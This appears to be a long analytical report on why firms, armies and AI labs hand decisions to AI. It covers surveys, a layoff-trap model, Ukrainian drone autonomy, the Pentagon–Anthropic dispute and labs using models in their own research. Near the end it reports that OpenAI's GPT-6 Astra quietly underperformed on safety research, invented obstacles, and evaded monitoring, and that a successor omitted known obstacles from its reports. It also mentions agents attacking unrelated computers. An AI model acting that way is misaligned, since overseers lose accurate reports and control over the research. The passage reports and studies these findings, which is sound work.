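A firm that has bought AI and gained nothing may be under competitive pressure, spending money only to avoid falling further behind, like the hauliers in the bidding game. But it may instead be investing. If AI costs a firm $2 million a year for three years and then earns it $5 million a year, a survey in the second year will show a loss, even though the decision was good. Or the firm may be copying others because it assumes that so many companies can't all be wrong.

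A firm may adopt AI because it expects gains, because its rivals use AI, or because it is imitating famous companies. All three kinds of firm would give the same answers in a survey of use and returns, but they would behave differently if circumstances changed. A firm that invests for the gains would be expected to stop if they fail to arrive, and a firm under competitive pressure would be expected to stop if its rivals do. An imitator may follow famous companies in any industry. For example, a builder that buys AI because banks are buying it can't be doing so for fear of losing customers to them.

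In a Boston Consulting Group survey, only 6 per cent of companies planned to scale back their investment in AI if it failed to deliver in 2026, according to Apotheker's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*. This is slightly better evidence that firms adopt AI because of pressure or imitation than that they adopt it as an investment, though a firm that expects gains over a decade might also keep spending after a bad year.

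Investors can also be too optimistic. Tinkoff and colleagues acknowledge that 32 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent of respondents in 2026 reported that it had. A firm that buys AI because of such forecasts would fail the performance test even without pressure from rivals, because it had no evidence that AI would do better.

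### What executives say about their motives

In a survey by the trade publisher PYMNTS, 34 per cent of finance chiefs at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion said their main reason for adopting AI was to increase output, 24 per cent said to stay competitive and 19 per cent said to make better decisions. PYMNTS's *34% of CFOs Say Productivity Is the Top Reason for AI Adoption* also reports that technology firms put more weight on keeping a competitive edge. These categories overlap, so the 24 per cent figure may not accurately measure how many large companies adopt AI mainly because of rivals. A company may want more output because a rival has cut its prices, and "staying competitive" could mean little more than keeping costs down.

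In the McKinsey survey, about 80 per cent of respondents said their organisation was pursuing efficiency with AI. The only other objectives in the published results are growth and innovation, so the results don't show how many respondents would have chosen keeping up with rivals. The central banks' survey is more reliable than the McKinsey survey, but it covered use and effects, not motives.

BCG's survey of 640 chief executives and 2,360 other leaders suggests that some chief executives may adopt AI to protect their own jobs. Half the chief executives believed their job security depended on getting AI right in 2026. Among the other leaders, more than half thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of an inadequate AI strategy. A chief executive may therefore buy AI even if she expects it to lose money, because she may lose her job if she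 refuses it and it works, whereas if it disappoints everyone, she will have made the same mistake as her peers. The company could then adopt AI because of how its board assigns blame, even though it would have survived without it.

BCG and McKinsey both sell advice on AI and benefit if executives feel they must hurry, but their surveys suggest that companies can hold back. Apotheker, a BCG partner, reports that 60 per cent of chief executives had deliberately slowed adoption because they worried about errors. Tinkoff and colleagues found that a fifth of organisations had limited their use of AI because of running costs. Companies that feared for their survival would probably be less willing to do either.

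### Whether competition speeds adoption

Good causal evidence on why firms adopt AI and what they gain from it seems to be scarce. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, state that competitive pressure accelerates adoption and cite Li, Huang and Shi (2025), in *Forced to Change?*. But that study examined pressure from the media. It found that when the media exposed problems in how listed American firms treated their workers, the coverage prompted the firms to invest in AI, which can reduce the number of people they employ. The problems included discrimination and unsafe conditions, according to the University of Miami (2025), where the researchers work.

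A firm in this position wants to protect its reputation. It isn't responding to a rival's use of AI, and it may not think that AI does the work better. Li and colleagues therefore provide evidence that outside pressure can lead to automation, but not that competition does.

The effect of rivals is hard to isolate because firms in the same industry often adopt AI together for reasons other than competition. In the S&P 500 study, 70 per cent of software and services companies had deeply integrated AI by 2025, but none of the banks had. Software companies may be adopting AI to keep up with one another, or AI may be more useful to them. A convincing study would need something that led some firms to adopt AI without making it more useful to their rivals. For instance, one region might subsidise AI for its furniture makers. If their competitors elsewhere then bought AI, but furniture makers who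 sold to other markets did not, competition would be the likely reason.

Early adoption patterns weakly suggest that fear of going under isn't the main reason firms adopt AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that listed American companies with an enterprise subscription to ChatGPT were larger and more valuable than those without one, and spent more on research. If fear were the main motive, struggling firms might be expected to adopt first. But strong companies also have strong rivals, and struggling ones may be unable to afford the change. Economists have also found that competition doesn't always encourage new technology. In an older study cited by Yu and colleagues, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

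### The AI layoff trap

Competition could also do damage because workers are customers too. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the laid-off workers have less to spend on what the industry sells.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do her work for $60, so replacing her saves $40. She recovers a quarter of her lost pay from other work or benefits, and would have spent 80 per cent of the remaining $75 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $60 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced her loses only $6 of this and gains $34 overall, while its rivals lose the other $54. But if all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $40 and loses $60 in sales, so each is $20 worse off.

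In general, let $s$ be the saving from automating a task and $N$ the number of firms. If workers earn $w$, spend a share $\lambda$ of their income in the industry and recover a share $\eta$ of what they lose, each automated task reduces the industry's sales by

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w.$$

A firm gains by automating a task if $s > \ell/N$, but the industry gains only if $s > \ell$. As in the bidding game, the firm gains the same amount whatever its rivals do, so foreseeing the outcome doesn't help. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole $60 loss itself.

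In the full model, some tasks can also be harder to automate than others, so firms automate only some of them. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, and workers recover 30 per cent of lost pay and spend half their income in the industry. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit. The model's equations imply that their profits are then the same as with no automation. These firms would have no reason to want a complete ban on AI, but all of them would gain from a limit. The common-ban test, which asks only about a ban, would therefore not detect the trap.

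More capable AI makes the problem worse in this model. If a firm's AI produces more than a worker does, the firm expects to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm has the same AI.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be $54 per task, the amount that rivals lose, so no firm would replace the worker to save $40. Firms would not keep to a voluntary agreement, and a basic income would help people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change what firms do. They acknowledge that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move it abroad.

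### How far the model depends on its assumptions

The trap exists only if laid-off workers do not soon earn as much as before. If they earned more, firms would automate too little. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work the model builds on, have argued that automation historically also created new tasks for people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses, and that there is little sign yet that AI will be different. Acemoglu and Restrepo also stress that wages fall when workers are plentiful, which makes automation less attractive. In the trap model, lower wages delay the problem but do not remove it.

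The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they did, some of the lost sales would return. The paper finds that this spending would reduce the excess automation but couldn't eliminate it when lost sales exceed the saving on wages.

A more serious difficulty seems to be that hardly anyone spends half their income, let alone 80 per cent, on the products of their own industry. When a furniture maker lays off staff, the workers' lost spending mostly hurts grocers, landlords and car dealers. The paper argues that counting other industries would make the problem larger. The total loss might be larger, but losses as big as those in these examples would then require much of the economy to automate at once.

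The model also measures welfare in money rather than goods. Firms in the basic version produce as much as before, so when spending falls, prices fall until everything is sold. Customers who kept their incomes can then buy more, but the paper's estimate of the overall loss leaves this out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make a similar concession about AI that raises output. The objection doesn't affect their prediction about profits, but it weakens the claim that everyone loses.

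### Looking for the trap in the data

If the model is right, profits should fall across an industry while its firms lay off large numbers of people, especially where many small firms use very capable AI. The available data don't show this. More than 90 per cent of executives in the central banks' survey reported no effect on employment, and Yu and colleagues found no large fall in headcount at big companies through 2025. There have been striking individual cases, such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say displacement has not reached the scale their prediction requires, and they present the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

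The S&P 500 study's finding that early adopters had lower margins than other companies does not show the predicted loss of profit, because in the trap, firms that refuse to automate do even worse. If nine of the ten firms in the example replace a worker, each of the ten loses $54 in sales. The nine also save $40 each, so they lose $14 overall, while the tenth loses the full $54. A researcher who compared them would find the adopters $40 ahead and might conclude that AI had raised their profits.

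For the same reason, the higher margins of deep adopters don't rule out a trap. A better test would compare the total profits of industries that automated heavily with those of industries that didn't. Even that could mislead if layoffs in one industry reduced sales in all the others.

### Slow organisations and fast rivals

The view Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) would explain the missing returns more simply. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that technology spreads much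 more slowly than it improves, partly because of safety concerns.

McKinsey found that nearly three quarters of the companies that reported large profits from AI had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. This is consistent with Tinkoff and colleagues' view that an organisation's ability to absorb change is increasingly the limiting factor. The redesign may have produced the profits, or companies may have been more willing to reorganise once AI had proved useful.

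If organisations change slowly, the competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI is somewhat less urgent. A firm doesn't lose its customers in the month after a rival buys a better model, because the rival may need years to reorganise around it. This would give firms time to test a system before delegating to it, and governments time to agree on rules.

But competitive pressure depends on the fastest firm, not the average one. If 6 per cent of companies profit greatly from AI, an industry of 20 firms would have about one such company, which might be enough to threaten the other 19. A new company has no old procedures to change. Human review and approval also slow organisations down, so a firm that wants to get ahead has a reason to remove them, as the companies do in Critch's and Hendrycks's scenarios.

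Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every check that slows things down. They ask, for example, whether regulators could make drug testing faster. But competing firms have difficulty telling a check that only slows them down from one that keeps people in control, especially when they are losing customers.

### Buying AI and letting it decide

Most of these figures count firms that have bought AI, but those firms may not have delegated anything to it. Chatterji and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found in the company's records that the text ChatGPT produced for enterprise customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together, and chat accounted for the overwhelming majority of use. Generating text was also the most common use of AI in the central banks' survey.

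Agents come closer to delegation, but in the McKinsey survey no more than 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling them up in any one business function. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, which leaves open whether a person approves the result. Companies that reported large profits from AI were more likely than others to have settled when a person must check its output, so there is little sign so far that the companies gaining most have done so by abandoning human checks.

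Some companies have delegated decisions to AI for years with little notice. Meta's annual report describes AI systems that rank the content in its apps. Employees couldn't approve every post that billions of people see, so the systems make these decisions themselves, within goals the company sets. To measure how much firms delegate in this way, researchers would need to know what share of a firm's prices, loans or orders takes effect without a person's approval. The main adoption surveys don't measure that, and increased spending on chatbots wouldn't show it either.

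A firm might also drop human approval without pressure from competitors, because reliable AI makes careful checking expensive to encourage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches this conclusion. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and her employer can see only whether the final result was right. If the AI makes one mistake in 100 and she would catch it, checking raises the chance of a correct result by one percentage point. She then needs a bonus of at least $100 for each correct result to make checking worthwhile, and the employer must pay it almost every time, even if she never checks. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000, the bonus has to be at least $1,000. Unless mistakes are extremely costly, the employer would do better to let the AI decide.

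## Military decisions and autonomous weapons

In war, a mistaken decision can kill civilians or a commander's own soldiers, so armed forces have a strong reason to keep people checking what machines do. But an enemy can exploit the delay that checking causes, or prevent checking by cutting the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The drone's software may then do better than the pilot only because the pilot can no longer control the drone.

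### Four decisions in an attack

An attack by drone involves at least four decisions: how to reach the area, which target to strike, whether to strike it, and how to steer over the last stretch. An army can delegate some of these and keep the others. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports the Red Cross's view that an operator who uses AI only for navigation, but picks the target and orders the strike herself, still makes the decision to attack. A person activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects and attacks a target. She may know that it searches for tanks, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that she may not know which one it will strike, or when or where.

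Activating such a weapon is still a human decision, but a less specific one. For example, an operator might approve an attack on any tank in a certain wood that morning without approving the particular tank the weapon finds. The Red Cross is especially worried about weapons that target people, because a soldier who drops his rifle and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds. A machine might have to understand a gesture to recognise his surrender.

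### Ukrainian drones under jamming

Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock, which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described to Business Insider in August 2026. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that the pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the software then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the drone carries on towards the target she chose. She has delegated only the final steering, but without the link she can't call off the strike if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

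Some drones can also navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with stored maps. But Zhluktenko said that every system now on the battlefield keeps a person substantially involved, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) likewise reported that pilots flew the drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight. He wrote that full autonomy might be technically possible, but that armies would hardly want it.

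Software seems to do more of the choosing in long-range strikes. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supplies that Ukrainian drone units publicise. This may not contradict Zhluktenko, since a person can be "involved" by picking a road and leaving the choice of lorry to the drone. It is hard to say how common each arrangement is because, as A News notes, public information doesn't always establish how involved people were in a particular attack.

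Ukraine says some of its drones did even more by themselves in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. It took drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. It says some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had planned the attack but did not approve those particular strikes.

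### How much jamming forces an army to give up

Russia jams Ukrainian drones to make them miss and would prefer that they had no software to fall back on, so it isn't coercing Ukraine into delegating in the narrow sense. This isn't quite the competitive pressure that firms face either, because jamming would hinder Ukrainian pilots even if Russia flew all its own drones by hand. The rivals test is based on what the other side delegates, so it wouldn't identify this pressure.

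The pressure may also force less delegation than it first appears to. Suppose a pilot hits her target 80 per cent of the time with a working link and 10 per cent of the time if the link fails. Target lock raises the second figure to 70 per cent. A fully autonomous drone, which picks its own target, hits 60 per cent of the time with or without a link. If the link fails on a share $j$ of flights, the hit rates in per cent are

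$$\text{pilot alone: } 80-70j \qquad \text{target lock: } 80-10j \qquad \text{fully autonomous: } 60.$$

When half of all links fail, the pilot alone hits 45 per cent of the time, the autonomous drone 60 per cent, and the pilot using target lock 75 per cent. With target lock, the pilot still chooses the target. An army that compared only the first two options would wrongly conclude that jamming had forced it to let drones choose their targets.

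However, target lock works only if the pilot sees the target before she loses the link. If the enemy can jam the drone many kilometres before that, she cannot mark a target, and the autonomous drone becomes the best one available. Stronger jamming therefore pushes an army to delegate first the final steering and then the choice of target. This would help explain why software does more in long-range strikes.

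The real hit rates matter here. Zhluktenko calls target lock "quite useful", but that is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement. A hit rate also leaves out the harm a drone could do without reaching its target. An expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could malfunction on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. To apply the performance test, an army would have to count strikes on wrong targets as well as misses.

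Some of this delegation would probably continue if the jamming stopped. One Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection even without jamming. UNIAN adds that Ukraine, whose army is smaller than Russia's, wants each operator to make fewer decisions and perhaps to control many drones at once. An operator controlling twenty drones may not be able to choose every target carefully, even with a perfect connection. Ukraine would then be delegating to save labour, as many firms do, although it is short of labour partly because a larger enemy attacked it.

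### Whether an adversary's speed compels delegation

Speed could force an army to delegate even if nobody jammed anything. Suppose a ship's radar detects missiles 9 kilometres away, and the crew needs 20 seconds to identify one and fire at it. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds, so the crew has time. One travelling at 600 metres per second arrives in 15, and the captain must either let a machine fire or risk being hit. If $D$ is the distance at which the ship detects the missile, $v$ the missile's speed and $h$ the time people need, they are too slow when

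$$\frac{D}{v} < h.$$

The enemy decides how fast the missile is, but the defender has some influence over the other two quantities. A radar placed further forward might detect the missile at 18 kilometres and restore the crew's 30 seconds. If a navy buys a faster automatic gun instead of the extra radar, its own planning has partly caused the lack of time.

Attackers usually have more freedom than defenders. A bomber parked at an air base will probably still be there a minute later, and before Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine had to move lorries full of drones into position, which gave people plenty of time to select targets. The problem for some of the drones later was a missing signal rather than a lack of time. Moving targets leave less time, and the experts in UNN mention situations where an operator would have to react within a fraction of a second. But many of these reactions involve steering,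 and a person could have decided earlier whether to attack.

Numbers may be harder to deal with than speed. If 500 drones attack at once and each needs 20 seconds of a person's attention, checking them all takes almost three hours of work. An army could train more people, but the enemy may be able to build drones faster than the army can train people to check them.

Commanders also want weapons they can rely on. A drone that attacks the wrong column may kill their own troops, and an unpredictable weapon is difficult to fit into a plan. This gives armies a selfish reason to keep people in charge, which somewhat weakens the prediction that competition will drive them out. Better AI would remove that reason, but a commander who wants a person to answer for every killing would still object to a perfectly reliable weapon.

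### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a new military command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." This argument from speed is mainly a case for buying and adapting equipment faster, not for letting machines decide when to fire. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

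In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The command's mission includes rapidly building cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheaper ones. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Army has already ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "fires", a term that covers artillery and missiles.

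These plans leave open who will choose the targets. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and a commander might satisfy it by deciding only where and when to switch a weapon on.

### The Geneva talks as a common-ban test

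Governments could ease the pressure on one another by agreeing on a common rule, and their positions on such a rule are a rough version of the common-ban test. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years preparing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the agreement uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. States have not yet decided whether the rules will be binding.

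InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The opponents argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. All 128 parties to the convention have to consent, so a few could block an agreement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a director of the organisation accuses some states of "weaponizing" this requirement. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once started. Few armies would want such weapons, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

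A state may oppose a ban because it wants the weapons whatever others do. It may also wish that nobody had them but expect its rivals to cheat. Suppose two rival states value the outcomes as the haulage firms did in the bidding game: 10 each if neither delegates, 7 each if both do, and 5 for a state that holds out alone. A state that would obey a ban, and thinks its rival would obey with probability $q$, expects

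$$10q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 5q.$$

This is more than 7 only if $q$ is above 0.4. A state that gives its rival a 30 per cent chance of complying would therefore oppose the ban even though it is trapped. A state could reasonably doubt its rival's compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

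The opponents' behaviour gives some clues about which reason applies. The United States presents autonomous systems as cheaper and more adaptable, which suggests that it wants many of them for those advantages. According to Al Bayan, Russia objected to the agenda and tried to confine speeches by the European Union and other observers to a single session. Its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. A state worried mainly about cheating would have more reason to ask for inspections than to delay the talks. But governments often hide their reasons in negotiations, and neither clue shows how these states would respond to a ban they could trust others to obey.

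Support for a ban is also ambiguous. A country that makes no autonomous weapons gives up little by voting against them, so the 100 supporters don't show that the leading military powers feel trapped. A government might also accept the rule proposed by the Red Cross but reject a ban on all military autonomy. The Red Cross rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would allow others with limits on what they target and where and how long they are used, provided that people can switch them off. Target lock would remain legal because a person picks the target.

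### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also pressure the company that makes the AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

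Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

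Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. The company complained that the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two restrictions (Fortune, 2026). The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

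The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing about who has the formal authority to decide whether to delegate, not about any plan to do it. The Pentagon has a reasonable point that voters can hold a government accountable for how it fights, but can't hold a company accountable in the same way. But a company that won't sell a product for a use it considers unsafe doesn't take over the military's decisions, since the military can buy from someone else.

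The dispute is also relevant to the performance test. Sellers usually have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so Anthropic's statement that Claude was not ready for this use deserves some weight. The statement isn't conclusive, because a company that advertises its concern for safety may also gain from refusing.

Hegseth's ultimatum was plainly a threat. On Nozick's account it did not coerce Anthropic, because the company did not comply, but it could still influence other suppliers. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October court filing in which 17 former officials warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might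 lead to such a designation.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a company that can't change a model it has delivered could still build limits into the next one.

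On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

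The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two restrictions in Lin's order, and it makes Anthropic's position sound less compatible with ordinary military work.

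Even a complete victory in court would not give Anthropic much influence over whether the Pentagon delegates the use of force to AI. Lin's order leaves the department free to choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. A restriction that all capable suppliers insisted on would be much harder to avoid, but competition gives each company a reason to accept contracts that others refuse.

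## AI companies that hand research to their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two suppliers in the Pentagon dispute, both use their own AI models to help build the next ones. For catastrophic risk, this may be the most important delegation, because whoever decides how to build the next models influences every decision that people later hand to those models. A haulier with a bad pricing system loses money until it buys a better one. But if an AI company lets a flawed model shape the training of its successor, the successor may inherit the flaw, which may then affect every hospital, bank and army that relies on it.

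The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. The danger could begin earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that better models do more of the research, so each new model arrives sooner and staff have less time to check it before it starts work on the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this acceleration as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task.

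### What the models do and what staff decide

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models write most of the code at major AI companies. Models also help run experiments. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes OpenAI researchers asking a model to repair an experiment's code, export data and carry out safety evaluations.

People still seem to choose most of the research. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work for a report published on 5 November. It found that human researchers remained in control and used models mainly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But it also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. OpenAI is trying to build an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

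Even a researcher who chooses every experiment depends on the model's account of the results. She will probably drop an idea that the model reports as a failure, especially if she approves its work as hastily as many programmers approve commands. She keeps formal authority over the research, but the model has some of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

Companies may not know how much influence they have handed over. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before being able to do all of it.

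### Research at twice the speed

By November, METR had found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version.

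Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. But the two figures could both be right. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes

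$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times as fast. With half the work going 12 times as fast, the result is 1.85. The half that people still do at the old speed would then take up 92 per cent of the time, and even an infinitely fast model couldn't push the total above 2 without taking over some of it. The better the models get, the more a company gains by letting them make the remaining decisions too. A company without a single rival would feel this temptation, though a rival would make it stronger.

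Anthropic had set a threshold for this situation: the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, who devised the analogy of the eight-year-old heir, wrote after reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy that it looked as if they already had. According to 80,000 Hours, reaching the threshold calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't require research to stop.

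### Whether the models do better

Companies have good reasons to delegate much of the work. In a separate METR report in November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A company that asks a model to make a program run faster can also measure the result the same day. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, too.

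A lab choosing what to research may need months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing, and it never sees what the ideas it rejected would have produced. Kapoor and colleagues observed that AI does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, which suggests it may do less well at choosing research. The doubling in speed isn't strong evidence about how well AI chooses, since people were still making most of these choices when METR measured the speed.

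The performance test also depends on the delegator's goals, and AI companies say they want models that are safe as well as capable. Companies can use benchmarks to check quickly whether a new model is more capable, but a flaw in its values might not show until the model has worked for a long time with little supervision. By then, it may have helped to train the next model.

### A model that did less than it could

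On 4 November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Researchers had noticed in August that it abandoned workable solutions and described obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested this impression with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. It changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

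The simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. IT之家 reports that the gap nearly disappeared when OpenAI excluded every case in which the model's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company had no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. But OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that the model hadn't expressed in its reasoning. It also didn't find the exact cause, although the gap had grown from almost nothing during one stage of training.

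Deliberate underperformance may be rare in everyday work. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without saying so in 0.25 per cent of staff requests about safety research, compared with 0.11 per cent of those about ordinary capabilities research. These figures are probably too low, because the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions that first worried researchers. OpenAI's monitoring had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

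By holding back silently, Astra in effect decided how much of the research would get done, although nobody had given it that decision. The third premise of AI Impacts' argument covers cases like this. If Astra had refused openly, the researcher would have stayed in charge, because she could have done the work herself or asked another model.

The result makes the case for delegating research to AI harder to establish, though it doesn't refute it. A company that measures a model only on capabilities research would overestimate how much the model contributes to safety research. The company also can't rely on the model's own account of why a project failed. To check that account, a person would have to repeat some of the work, or a different model would have to try the same task under a different description. Either check takes time, which reduces the savings that made delegation attractive.

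GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's tests found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

### Companies that say they would slow down together

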